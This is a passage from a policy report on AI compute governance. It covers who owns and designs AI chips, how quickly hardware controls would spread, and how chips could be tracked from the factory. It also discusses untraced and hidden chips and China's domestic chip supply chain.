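If Google DeepMind did nearly all its work on TPUs, Google designed the chips, operated them and developed AI on them for about a quarter of the computing power that these five companies used. That share was about a tenth of the 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks were probably in operation worldwide. Meta owns most of its data centres but relies mainly on other companies' chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

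The share could grow. Tan expects both OpenAI and Anthropic to run their own data centres eventually. OpenAI could then train or run models on chips it had designed, in buildings it controlled, without a cloud firm keeping separate records. Checks on cloud customers would no longer cover one of the most important customers.

In some ways, custom chips are easier to oversee than GPUs sold around the world, because they belong to a few large companies that a government can identify, inspect and fine. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that the five biggest American owners, Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, had 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, most of it in TPUs. Ownership has become more concentrated, while Nvidia's share of sales has stayed about the same. Inspecting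 five owners might be easier than persuading several designers to change their chips.

The chips can also be concentrated in a few places. Epoch AI estimates that about a million of Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2s were at two sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, at the end of 2025. The estimate is based partly on satellite images and uses no data from the chips themselves. Inspectors with access to both sites could have counted most of the world's Trainium2s.

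Without access, outsiders could not have counted the chips accurately. The estimate for the Indiana site alone ranges from 500,000 to 1 million. The original estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2s, which relied heavily on that site and one other, was 1.1 million too high. If a frontier training run needs at most 100,000 chips, an error of that size could conceal several runs. Satellite images can help find a large data centre, but someone has to go inside or check the company's records to count its chips.

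### When Google sells TPUs to others

Google long kept its TPUs in its own data centres and rented them to other companies, but it has now started selling whole systems. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, identified Anthropic as a customer for at least a million TPUs and Meta as another large customer.

The amounts are big enough to affect oversight. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* describes an agreement in April 2026 for about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. By September, Broadcom planned to deliver 1 gigawatt of Ironwood chips to Anthropic in 2026 and 5 gigawatts of TPU 8i in 2027. An Ironwood chip uses up to 960 watts, and a data centre typically needs about twice as much power as its chips, so 1 gigawatt is enough for about

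$$\frac{10^9}{2 \times 960} \approx 520{,}000 \text{ chips},$$

or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That is about as much computing power as Anthropic used in total at the end of 2025.

After a sale like this, the chip's designer and owner are again separate companies. Google can vouch for a TPU in Anthropic's data centre much as Nvidia vouches for a GPU in Microsoft's, and Anthropic has reason to want proof that the hardware is genuine and that Google can't read its models. This could encourage Google to offer outsiders an attestation service for TPUs. But Google is not neutral, because it competes with Anthropic in AI models and has invested in the company.

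A regulator could also attach conditions to the sale, but only if the law covered it. The Chip Security Act would not cover a sale from Google to Anthropic for a data centre in Texas, so Congress would have to pass another law before regulators could use such sales to oversee domestic training.

If more companies own TPUs, the chips could also be resold or stolen. Few people have had a reason to smuggle TPUs, because they worked only in Google's buildings, with Google's networks and software. Once many customers own complete systems and know how to run them, a second-hand market becomes possible and location checks become more useful. That market will probably develop slowly, because TPUs work best in large connected groups, and a row of racks is harder to smuggle than a box of graphics cards.

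Ownership figures will become less reliable as these sales grow. Epoch AI (2026) has counted every TPU as Google's and plans to revisit this now that outside customers can buy them. Ownership may also be complicated, since the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone are helping to finance more than 20 gigawatts of equipment for OpenAI and Anthropic. A rule that makes the owner responsible should specify whether the owner is the investor that paid for the chips or the developer that uses them.

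### How rarely developers disclose their hardware

A regulator deciding which chip designers to approach would want to know which chips developers use to train their models, but that information often isn't public. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, looked for it in the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They found no sign of the training hardware for more than 40% of them.

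The team searched each model's description page, its code on GitHub and any linked research paper. A program looked for terms that point to a chipmaker, such as "CUDA" for Nvidia's software or "Trainium" for Amazon's chips, and passed unclear cases to a language model to classify. Nvidia was the most common result, at 1,581 of 3,876 models, or 41%.

The search could have overcounted Nvidia, because a developer that trained its model on other hardware might still mention CUDA if users can run the model on an Nvidia GPU. It could also have missed disclosures published elsewhere, and Ríos and colleagues note that some information appears only in Chinese-language announcements. The audit gives equal weight to a small model trained on one GPU and a large one trained on thousands, so its 41% is not comparable with Nvidia's share of computing power.

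Developers of closed models seem to disclose no more about their hardware. Epoch AI has hardware information for only 38% of the closed models in its database of notable models, and some of that comes from sources other than the developer. Ríos and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic have each been publicly linked to Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, but neither company says which chips trained which model.

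A limit on training would have to count computation on different companies' chips, even for a single developer, because some developers mix chips in one project. Amazon, for example, trained its Nova Pro model on both Nvidia hardware and its own Trainium chips. If only Nvidia's chips had meters, a regulator adding up their readings would miss part of the computation and might wrongly conclude that the run was below a legal threshold.

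Lack of disclosure is one of the easiest gaps to close, because a law could require developers to name their chips and say how many they used. Checking the answers would be harder, but it might not always require access to the hardware. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, and Ríos and colleagues cite research suggesting that these differences can reveal which hardware is running a model. However, the test would not identify the chips used to train the model, which may be different.

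### Start-ups and chips designed by AI

Start-ups account for very little of the world's AI computing power, but investors are putting a lot of money into them. Cerebras, one of the more established, makes a single processor from most of a silicon wafer, which manufacturers would normally cut into dozens of chips. It has a large contract with OpenAI, but Epoch AI found little information about its revenue or shipments. Regulators should be careful about rules that count chips, because Cerebras's current one has an area of about 46,000 square millimetres, 57 times that of an H100. A rule that allowed training on up to 16 chips would let a Cerebras customer use as much silicon as about 900 H100s.

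Etched, which investors valued at \$21 billion in August 2026, designs chips that run only transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models. Such a chip can devote more of its circuits to the calculations transformers need, but it could become useless if developers moved to a different type of model. A regulator can't tell from the valuation how many chips Etched will sell, as Graphcore was also valued in the billions and sold very little.

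AI could make it much easier to start a chip company. Architect Labs says AI designed an accelerator for it in two weeks. Nobody has yet made and tested the chip, so it isn't clear whether the design works or how it would compare with a TPU. Google has used AI for a narrower task, arranging blocks of circuits on several generations of TPU.

Besides designing a chip, a new company has to get manufacturing capacity at a foundry, buy memory, test the finished chips and write software that customers will use. If a chip took 30 months from the first plans to the first sale, and design took 18 of them, cutting design to two weeks would still leave a process of more than a year. Tachyum had a detailed design for years but never had a chip to sell, and Intel's Gaudi sold poorly even though it worked.

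Faster chip design would nevertheless make controls built into silicon harder to maintain. Established firms could release new versions more often, and a cloud firm that now uses one chip for many purposes could order a separate chip for each. Engineers would have to adapt the controls to each design and check that they still worked.

If an AI program can design an accelerator in two weeks, it should also be able to fit a standard security circuit into one, which would remove much of the cost of adding controls for a start-up. Inspection may then become the slow part, because an inspector would have to confirm that the circuit really controls the chip before a foundry starts making it, in a design that perhaps no engineer fully understands.

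## How soon a new control would cover most computing power

A control built into new chips does not affect chips already in service. Whether it arrives in time depends on how long engineers take to develop it and how quickly chips that have it come to supply most computing power. Ansari, citing the CNAS report by Aarne and colleagues, gives the usual estimate of 18 months to four years for development and about four more years for wide deployment. On that estimate, a programme that started now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

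At the market's current growth rate, a control built into every new chip could cover most of the world's AI computing power within a year or two, because owners add chips so quickly that most of that power is always fairly new. An estimate of four years for deployment therefore looks too long. But growth makes delays in developing the control more harmful, because each month of delay adds millions of chips without it.

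### Fitting a control into a chip generation

CNAS's estimate of 18 months is a best case that assumes serious effort from the leading firms. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an essay on a forecasting blog, splits the estimate into stages. Firmware updates with weak security would take months, and hardware that reveals or resists tampering would take longer. The essay suggests taking about a year off the later stages because companies such as Tamper Sec and Earendil already have partial solutions, but its author is unsure, since chip designers might prefer to build their own version from scratch.

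Once a control built into silicon is finished, it also has to wait for a new chip. Nvidia's generations come about two years apart. By Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, Nvidia sold its first H100s in the third quarter of 2022 and its first Blackwell B200s in the fourth quarter of 2024. Rubin, the next generation, has only recently begun to ship, and Nvidia had recorded no sales of it by the end of July 2026, according to Epoch AI. AMD releases chips more often. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) dates AMD's MI300X to December 2023, the MI325X to October 2024 and the MI350 to June 2025, though the MI325X was mainly an MI300X with more memory.

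If Nvidia keeps releasing a new generation every two years, the one after Rubin will go on sale in late 2028 and the next in late 2030. Engineers who began now and took 18 months would finish in mid-2028, probably too late to change a chip due out a few months later. The control would then not ship until late 2030, unless Nvidia released a revised version in between, as it did when the B300 followed the B200. The world's AI computing power currently grows about sixfold in two years, so missing a generation by a few months could leave six times as many chips without the control.

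### How coverage grows

Call the computing power of the installed base $K$ on the day the first controlled chips go on sale, and suppose it grows by a factor $g$ each year. After $T$ years it is $Kg^T$, of which $K(g^T - 1)$ is new. If a share $s$ of the new computing power carries the control, the covered fraction of the total is

$$\frac{sK(g^T - 1)}{Kg^T} = s\,(1 - g^{-T}).$$

This assumes that growth is steady, that nobody retires a chip and that nobody adds the control to a chip already sold.

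Total AI computing power is usually said to have grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, a figure that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also uses. That rate is now too high, because it includes the 2023 boom and the chip designers that Epoch AI added to its data along the way. The total grew only 2.6 times in the past year, and annual growth will settle at 2.5 times if sales keep to the trend in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

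| Yearly growth | Share of new computing power with the control | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 100% | 70% | 91% | 99% |
| 2.5 times | 100% | 60% | 84% | 97% |
| 1.5 times | 100% | 33% | 56% | 80% |
| 3.3 times | 65% | 45% | 59% | 64% |
| 2.5 times | 65% | 39% | 55% | 63% |
| 1.5 times | 65% | 22% | 36% | 52% |

The faster total computing power grows, the sooner chips with a new control make up most of it. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, a control in every new chip would reach half of all computing power in about nine months. With 1.5-fold growth, reaching half would take 20 months, and four years would be a fair estimate for wide deployment.

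Growth in sales of computing power could plausibly slow to 1.5 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year, so sales would still grow at about that rate if spending stopped rising. To keep growth at 2.5 times, spending has to rise by a factor of $2.5/1.49 \approx 1.7$ every year. Spending on AI chips and data centres will approach \$1 trillion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If it then rose 1.7 times a year, it would reach about \$8 trillion a year by 2030. Sales growth will probably slow before then, and it has already fallen from about six times a year in 2023.

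Coverage cannot rise above the share $s$, however long the control is in force. If Nvidia's share of sales stayed at 65%, a control on its chips alone could never cover much more than 65% of the total. The limit would be lower still if the law required the control only on exports. If half of all new computing power stayed in the United States, coverage could then not pass 50%, even if every designer complied.

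A designer that adopts a control late reduces coverage much less than one that never adopts it. Suppose Nvidia adopted a control first, Google a year later, and AMD and Amazon a year after that. With their 2025 shares of sales and growth of 2.5 times a year, coverage three years after Nvidia's launch would be about 84%, compared with 90% if all four had started together. The difference is small because most of the computing power would date from the last year, when all four were taking part. A government could therefore reasonably begin with the designer that is closest to ready, as long as it had some way of making the others follow.

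### A check against the H100

We can test the formula on Nvidia's last complete change of generation by treating the H100's circuits as if they were a new control. Epoch AI has estimated each generation's share of Nvidia's total computing power up to the end of 2024. The Hopper generation, which includes the H100, went on sale in the third quarter of 2022.

| Time since Hopper went on sale | Growth in Nvidia's total | Coverage by the formula | Hopper's actual share |
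|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 times | 39% | 17% |
| 2 years | 4.3 times | 77% | 69% |

The formula greatly overestimated how quickly Hopper chips would spread in the first year because Nvidia kept selling the older A100 in large numbers. Epoch AI's sales estimates imply that Hopper chips supplied 8% of Nvidia's new computing power in their first quarter on sale, 42% in the second, 70% in the third and 87% in the fourth. After that, nearly every new chip was a Hopper and the error shrank.

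The change to Blackwell looks similar. By January 2026 the B300 was earning most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If a control arrives with a new generation, a regulator should therefore expect it to cover little computing power in the first year and close to the share given by the formula after two. A government could speed this up by banning sales of the old version, though buyers would object if the new one was scarce.

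New chips also take time to install. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, as Epoch AI assumes, but only 12 million if it took two. A new control would therefore take three to six months longer to cover most of the computing power in use than to cover most of the computing power sold.

### The chips sold before the control exists

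Coverage of 91% sounds nearly complete, but the other 9% could be a great many chips. When Epoch AI published its first count in January 2026, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the total was more than 15 million H100-equivalents. At 3.3 times a year, 18 months of development would have raised it to

$$15 \text{ million} \times 3.3^{1.5} \approx 90 \text{ million}$$

before the first controlled chip went on sale.

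With the newer figures the problem is larger, because the starting point has moved. Twenty million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, growing 2.6 times, make about 52 million at the end of 2026. If development began now, took 18 months and missed no chip generation, the total at launch in mid-2028 would be

$$52 \text{ million} \times 2.5^{1.5} \approx 200 \text{ million}.$$

The 200 million chips sold before the control's launch would be enough for 2,000 frontier training runs at once if each run needed 100,000 H100s, the upper end of Barnett's range. Two years after launch, the control could cover 84% of computing power, but all of those older chips would still exist.

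Most of them would not be available for a secret training run. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough for 15 such runs, but its location is public. If the five biggest American owners kept their 71% share of the world's computing power, everyone else would have about 58 million of the 200 million. A group that obtained 1% of that 58 million would have 580,000, enough for five runs.

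How much the leftover chips matter also depends on what a regulator wants to prevent. The computation used to train frontier language models has been growing fivefold every year, twice as fast as sales of chips. If the largest runs kept growing at that rate and took the same length of time, a run that needs 100,000 H100s today would need about 28 million by mid-2030, and the 200 million old chips could support only seven such runs. The old chips would therefore be less of a problem for a regulator that wants to oversee the most advanced models, but they would still be a problem for one that wants to keep a particular ability out of reach, because the amount of hardware needed for that ability shrinks each year.

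A delayed control starts later and, if growth has slowed by then, also spreads more slowly. If computing power grows 2.5 times a year until mid-2028 and 1.5 times a year afterwards, a control that was ready today and went into every new chip would cover 79% of the total by the end of 2028. A control ready in mid-2028 would cover 18% by then and only 56% by mid-2030, because data centres would have installed many uncontrolled chips during the fast growth and would add controlled ones more slowly afterwards. The best time to introduce a control is early in a period of fast growth, and much of the present one has already passed.

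Announcing a control in advance could make this worse. Buyers who did not want it would have a reason to order early, and Barnett warns that governments expecting restrictions might also stockpile chips. In the example above, about 150 million H100-equivalents would go on sale between now and the launch. A regulator could record who bought these chips even without the control, and Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold and distributed.

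### How long old chips stay in use

People disagree about how long AI chips last, partly because the answer affects the profits of the companies that own them. A firm that spreads the cost of a chip over six years reports a smaller expense each year than one that spreads it over three. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) describes investors' worries that the big cloud firms have miscalculated this expense, but also cites an analyst who says older chips are still put to good use and do not lose value that fast.

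The rental market in 2026 supports the analyst's view. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of the year. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to \$15 billion a year. Owners are unlikely to scrap working chips while competitors will pay that much for them. This could change if supply caught up with demand, since an old chip uses more electricity for the same work and takes up space that a new one could fill.

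A generation of chips loses importance well before the chips wear out. Epoch AI finds that older Nvidia generations tend to supply less than half of the total computing power of Nvidia's chips about four years after their introduction. This is mostly because sales of newer chips increase the total. Epoch AI does not explicitly subtract retired chips from its sales totals, but it thinks retirements have made little difference so far.

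Retiring old chips would raise coverage more in a slower-growing market. If owners replaced a fifth of their uncontrolled chips with controlled ones every year, coverage after two years would be 90% instead of 84% if total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, and 72% instead of 56% if it grew 1.5-fold.

The uncontrolled chips would not disappear quickly, because rapid growth means most of them would be new when the control launched. If total computing power grows 2.5 times a year, 60% of the computing power in service on launch day would be less than a year old. If every chip lasted exactly six years, that 60% would still be running five years after launch. In the earlier example, this is about 120 million H100-equivalents in mid-2033.

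Some of those chips would be resold. When a large cloud firm replaces its H100s, it may sell them to smaller companies in other countries, and chips that had been easy to find in one building could end up in hundreds of buildings. A control on new chips would encourage this trade by making older chips more attractive to anyone who wanted to avoid the control. If 2% of the 200 million H100-equivalents were resold in a year, that would be 4 million. Barnett adds that smuggled chips may have no formal records, so investigators can't trace them through bank transfers or shipping documents.

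Resale gives a government a chance to apply a new control to chips already sold. The Chip Security Act would also cover transfers abroad, so a seller in another country who followed the law would have to arrange an audit or a timing check for chips that had been exported without either.

### Updating chips already sold

A firmware update is the only kind of control inside the chip that could be added to chips already in use, and it would also be ready sooner. If designers started now and finished in six months, as Petrie roughly estimates, about 82 million H100-equivalents would be in service at launch instead of 200 million. Some of those 82 million could receive the update.

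If the update reaches a fraction $r$ of the computing power already in service, coverage becomes

$$s\,(1 - g^{-T}) + r\,g^{-T}.$$

Suppose only Nvidia adopts the control (so $s$ is 65%), growth is 2.5 times, and owners update half of the old stock.

| | At launch | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips only | 0% | 39% | 55% |
| New chips and updates | 50% | 59% | 63% |

The update provides nearly all its benefit in the first year, when a control built into new chips covers hardly any computing power. After two years, the update adds only eight percentage points of coverage.

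By then, most of the computing power without the control would come from other designers' chips. With $s$ at 65%, new chips without the control would exceed the whole original stock after about 18 months, even if nobody updated anything. A regulator with limited time might therefore do better to bring Google into the scheme than to track down the last old GPUs.

If the H100 can take an update, as Petrie infers, few of Nvidia's chips would be too old for one. By Epoch AI's estimates, the older A100 and the A800, the version made for the Chinese market, make up only about 2% of the Nvidia computing power sold from the start of 2022 to the end of 2025.

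The number of chips is also manageable. A *New York Times* article quoted in *Weekly*, a newsletter on the chip industry, put the world's AI chips at about 20 million in July 2026. Large owners already install firmware on thousands of machines at a time, so persuading the five biggest to adopt the control would cover far more computing power than a public campaign aimed at everyone else.

The people with the most to hide would be the last to install a firmware update, and they could run large training jobs with a small share of the world's computing power. Smugglers may have taken 450,000 chips into China. Even if all of them were H100s, they would account for less than 3% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, but they would be enough for four training runs of 100,000 chips each. An update that reached every lawful owner would not prevent those runs.

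## Whether advanced chip production will stay concentrated

Google, Amazon, AMD and Nvidia compete with one another, but all of them depend on TSMC for manufacturing and on the same three companies for memory. If governments recorded every AI chip from the day it was made, smugglers would find it harder to collect chips unnoticed, whichever company had designed them. Some supporters of oversight therefore think that turnover among designers matters little, and they are largely right about chips made outside China. But China is building a supply chain that American rules can't reach.

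### The suppliers that designers share

Most advanced AI chips need three scarce inputs: logic dies, which are the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and advanced packaging to join the two. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic dies, according to Epoch AI. By the formula that gives an effective number of 2.1 AI chip designers, the effective number of foundries is only

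$$\frac{1}{0.9^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.2.$$

TSMC also controls nearly all the capacity for CoWoS, the packaging method that the leading designers use. The foundries depend on ASML of the Netherlands, the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. The last column of the table shows how much of each input Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used in total.

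| Input | Main suppliers | Share used by the four designers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic dies | TSMC | About 12% |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | Over 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Over 90%, by value |
| EUV machines | ASML | Not applicable |

Packaging plants and memory makers are better places to look for undeclared AI chips than TSMC's advanced wafer production. Most of those wafers are for phones and other products, while nearly all the chips that pass through a CoWoS packaging line are AI chips.

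Advanced chip production has stayed concentrated despite very fast growth. TSMC could package about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and about 70,000 two years later, and no rival reached a comparable scale. Memory makers have also become more important. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from about half of the cost of an AI chip's components in early 2024 to two-thirds by the end of 2025.

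### Tracking a chip from the factory

A tracking system could follow each chip through four stages:

1. The foundry reports how many working dies it has made, of which design and for which customer.
2. The packaging plant reports the dies and memory it has received and the chips it has finished. Each finished chip gets an identifier.
3. The server maker records which chips are in each machine and who bought it.
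4. The data centre confirms that the machine has arrived, and inspectors visit a sample of sites to check.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a cryptographic identifier, built into the hardware or linked to the firmware, and recording the chip's owner, location and declared purpose in a central registry. A printed serial number would be easier to introduce but easier to copy.

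Reports from different companies can be checked against each other. Suppose memory makers delivered 288 million gigabytes of HBM for Nvidia's B300, which uses 288 gigabytes per chip, and packaging plants declared 900,000 finished B300s. Those chips would use only about 259 million gigabytes, leaving enough memory for another 100,000. The plants would have to show that the missing memory was in a warehouse or had gone to waste. To hide the extra chips, several companies would have to falsify their records in matching ways.

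A regulator would also get some warning. Epoch AI estimates that foundries make the dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships, and that packaging happens about eight weeks before shipping. If a start-up placed its first large order, its chips would be in the register months before any customer could use them. The main advantage of factory tracking over a control that each designer has to build is that the start-up would not have to supply keys or write special firmware, and the regulator would not have to understand the design.

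Some chip designs would avoid part of the system. Cerebras's wafer-sized processor keeps its working memory on the wafer and uses no HBM, so it would appear only in the foundry's records. Groq's first chip also used no HBM, and GlobalFoundries made it with an older process, so it would not have appeared in a register limited to HBM and TSMC's newest production lines. The register should therefore cover any chip above a certain performance level, with packaging and memory records as a check.

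Tracking gets harder once chips leave the factory, because they may pass through several sellers. IAPS considers it infeasible to follow the full paper trail of every exported chip, partly because liability is hard to establish after a third party resells one. It proposes that auditors trace a random sample of chips from manufacturer to final data centre. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes adding random factory inspections to check that no production line is making unregistered AI chips.

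Even a perfect register would not show what a data centre was doing with its chips.

### The chips nobody has traced

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an international AI agreement into three tasks. Governments must stop monitored data centres from breaking the rules, make sure new chips go only to monitored data centres, and find existing chips hidden elsewhere. Eight earlier proposals focused more on monitored data centres than on new or hidden chips.

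Koopmanschap and Barten asked which task would fail first if developers learned to train a dangerous model with fewer chips. Monitored chips would remain fairly easy to oversee, because inspectors would know where they were and could have them switched off as a last resort. New chips would still come from a handful of factories. But smaller hidden clusters would be much harder to find:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside |
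|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning on a 12-metre container |

One computer program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and an intelligence agency could presumably do better. But searching for smaller data centres also means checking many more sites. There are somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

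Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures to estimate how many AI chips might already be hidden. Of 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. These numbers match Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents, so they probably measure computing power rather than individual chips.

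Knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. Epoch AI had identified data centres containing about 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for ten training runs of 100,000 H100s each. Most of these chips probably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has investigated, so a million is better read as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster than as an estimate.

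If about 5% of the world's computing power remained untraced, the untraced amount would rise to about 2.6 million H100-equivalents as the total grew to 52 million by the end of 2026. Tracking chips from the factory would stop the untraced amount from growing, so inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than old ones, and notes that some existing chips may be in military data centres that a government would not want to open to foreign inspectors. Even a government that knew where all its own chips were would have to convince its rivals that it had no others. Barnett warns that once chips have spread widely, reversing the spread might be practically impossible.

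### New foundries outside China

Some of TSMC's competitors are winning orders. In 2025 Samsung agreed to make chips for Tesla in Texas under a contract worth \$16.5 billion. Intel offers to make chips for other companies, and Rapidus, a company backed by the Japanese government, plans to start mass production of advanced chips in 2027. If all three succeeded, a register would need reports from four foundries rather than mostly from one. That would be manageable, especially since all four would be in the United States or countries allied with it.

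Elon Musk's planned Terafab, an enormous chip factory supplying Tesla and his other companies, would be a much larger change. If it made their AI chips, companies under one person's control could design, manufacture, own and use the same hardware. No independent foundry would then have a record of how many chips existed, so a regulator would have to put its own inspectors in Terafab to find out.

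Terafab would still depend on outside suppliers. It would almost certainly need ASML's machines, and its chips would probably need memory from one of the three main makers unless it produced its own. New foundries also usually take years to make advanced chips reliably. TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026) counts ten of ASML's newest type of EUV machine in operation, at only four customers. A government that registered each machine at delivery would learn of a new factory long before the factory produced a chip.

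Ansari reports that the technology to monitor the construction of new factories is ready, and that satellite images and electricity records can confirm that an existing factory has closed. Barnett thinks a new manufacturing method that doesn't need huge factories is possible but unlikely in the near term, because such methods have historically taken decades to mature. Production outside China is therefore likely to stay concentrated enough to track for at least the next several years.

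### China's domestic chips

Huawei designs most of the AI chips that China produces for itself. Other suppliers include Cambricon, Hygon, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) takes these figures from the market research firm IDC.

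Five named Chinese suppliers together had 47% of the market. IDC tracks six others, so the domestic share was between 47% and 66%. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, put the domestic share above half in July, but that figure seems to come from a forecast. DIGITIMES's *中國AI晶片加速自主化 2026年本土方案比重望突破50%* (2026) attributes it to Goldman Sachs, which expected domestic chips to pass 50% of shipments for 2026 as a whole.

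Other forecasts go much further. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* attributes the 90% forecast to TrendForce. It also reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein that Nvidia's share of that market would fall from 66% in 2024 to 40% in 2025 and 8% in 2026.

A 90% market share for Chinese suppliers in China might reflect shortages as much as success. TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese AI chips to grow by at least 83% in 2026. Chinese suppliers sold about 1.6 million AI chips of all kinds in 2025, out of roughly 4 million sold in the country. If sales of all their AI chips grew by 83%, they would sell about 3 million in 2026. That would be 90% of the market only if total sales fell to about 3.3 million.

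The estimates of Nvidia's sales also conflict. Jensen Huang said in May that the company's share in China was zero, and Tom's Hardware says Nvidia officially shipped no new accelerators there in the first half of the year. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not explain which products made up the 34% market share it attributed to Nvidia.

Smuggling may account for some of these chips. Senators asked Huang about smuggled chips at a hearing on 3 December (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But 678,000 chips in six months is more than smugglers are thought to have taken into China in all of 2024 and 2025, so smuggling probably can't explain the entire difference. IDC may be counting older stock or deliveries that Nvidia does not consider sales to China.

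China's position looks much weaker when measured by computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, counting their Nvidia chips, and that their share had been falling. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If smugglers had brought in 450,000 H100s, the share would rise to about 8%.

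Even 5% is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, enough for 11 training runs of 100,000 H100s each if their owners pooled the chips. China's supply chain therefore already matters for a treaty meant to prevent any such run, though it does not yet matter much for a rule meant to cover most of the world's computing power.

### What Chinese factories still lack

China's leading foundry, SMIC, has no EUV machines because the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell them to China. SMIC instead uses older lithography machines and exposes the same layer several times to print fine patterns. This works, but it is slower and usually spoils more chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype EUV machine, which had not yet produced a working chip. The Chinese government was aiming for 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

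Memory may be just as serious a limit. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were already making HBM2 and had announced plans to ship HBM3 by 2026. Nvidia's B300 uses HBM3E, which can transfer data about four times as fast per stack as HBM2. Chinese companies seem to have stockpiled foreign memory before the US restricted its export in December 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, about 38% of the HBM supplied in the last quarter of 2024 did not go to the four big American designers, which Epoch AI considers consistent with reports of stockpiling. Huawei has since announced its own memory for its newer chips.

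Huawei has also used dies from TSMC, despite US rules that should have prevented it. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese company whose order appeared to match the die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. In March 2025 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited government officials who said Huawei had obtained more than 2 million TSMC dies through front companies.

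The case weakens the argument for relying on concentrated production. TSMC made almost all the world's advanced dies and was trying to obey the law, but a very large order still went to a customer it was forbidden to supply. It had counted the dies it made, apparently without knowing who would use them.

Tracking the dies after they left the foundry would probably have revealed the problem, because two million dies should have led to at least a million finished processors in known data centres, and an auditor who asked for their locations would not have received a good answer. The US adopted part of this idea in January 2025. Its rules now presume that an advanced die is a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer ordered it, or the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has too few transistors to be one.

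The TSMC dies also make Huawei's sales a poor guide to what Chinese factories can produce. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses one of the dies and its 910C uses two, so 2 million dies would be enough for between 1 million and 2 million chips. The stockpile could have supplied much of the total of about 1.4 million AI chips of all types that Huawei sold between January 2025 and June 2026. Huawei's next design, the Ascend 950, needs new dies, so its sales will be better evidence of Chinese capacity.

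Experts disagree about how far behind China is in advanced chip production. Ansari cites one assessment that it is "generations behind" in areas such as EUV, another that its newest chips are close to recent Western designs, and a third that self-sufficiency is years or even decades away. All three could be partly right, because a country can design a good chip well before it can manufacture millions of them.

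### Did export controls cause the shift?

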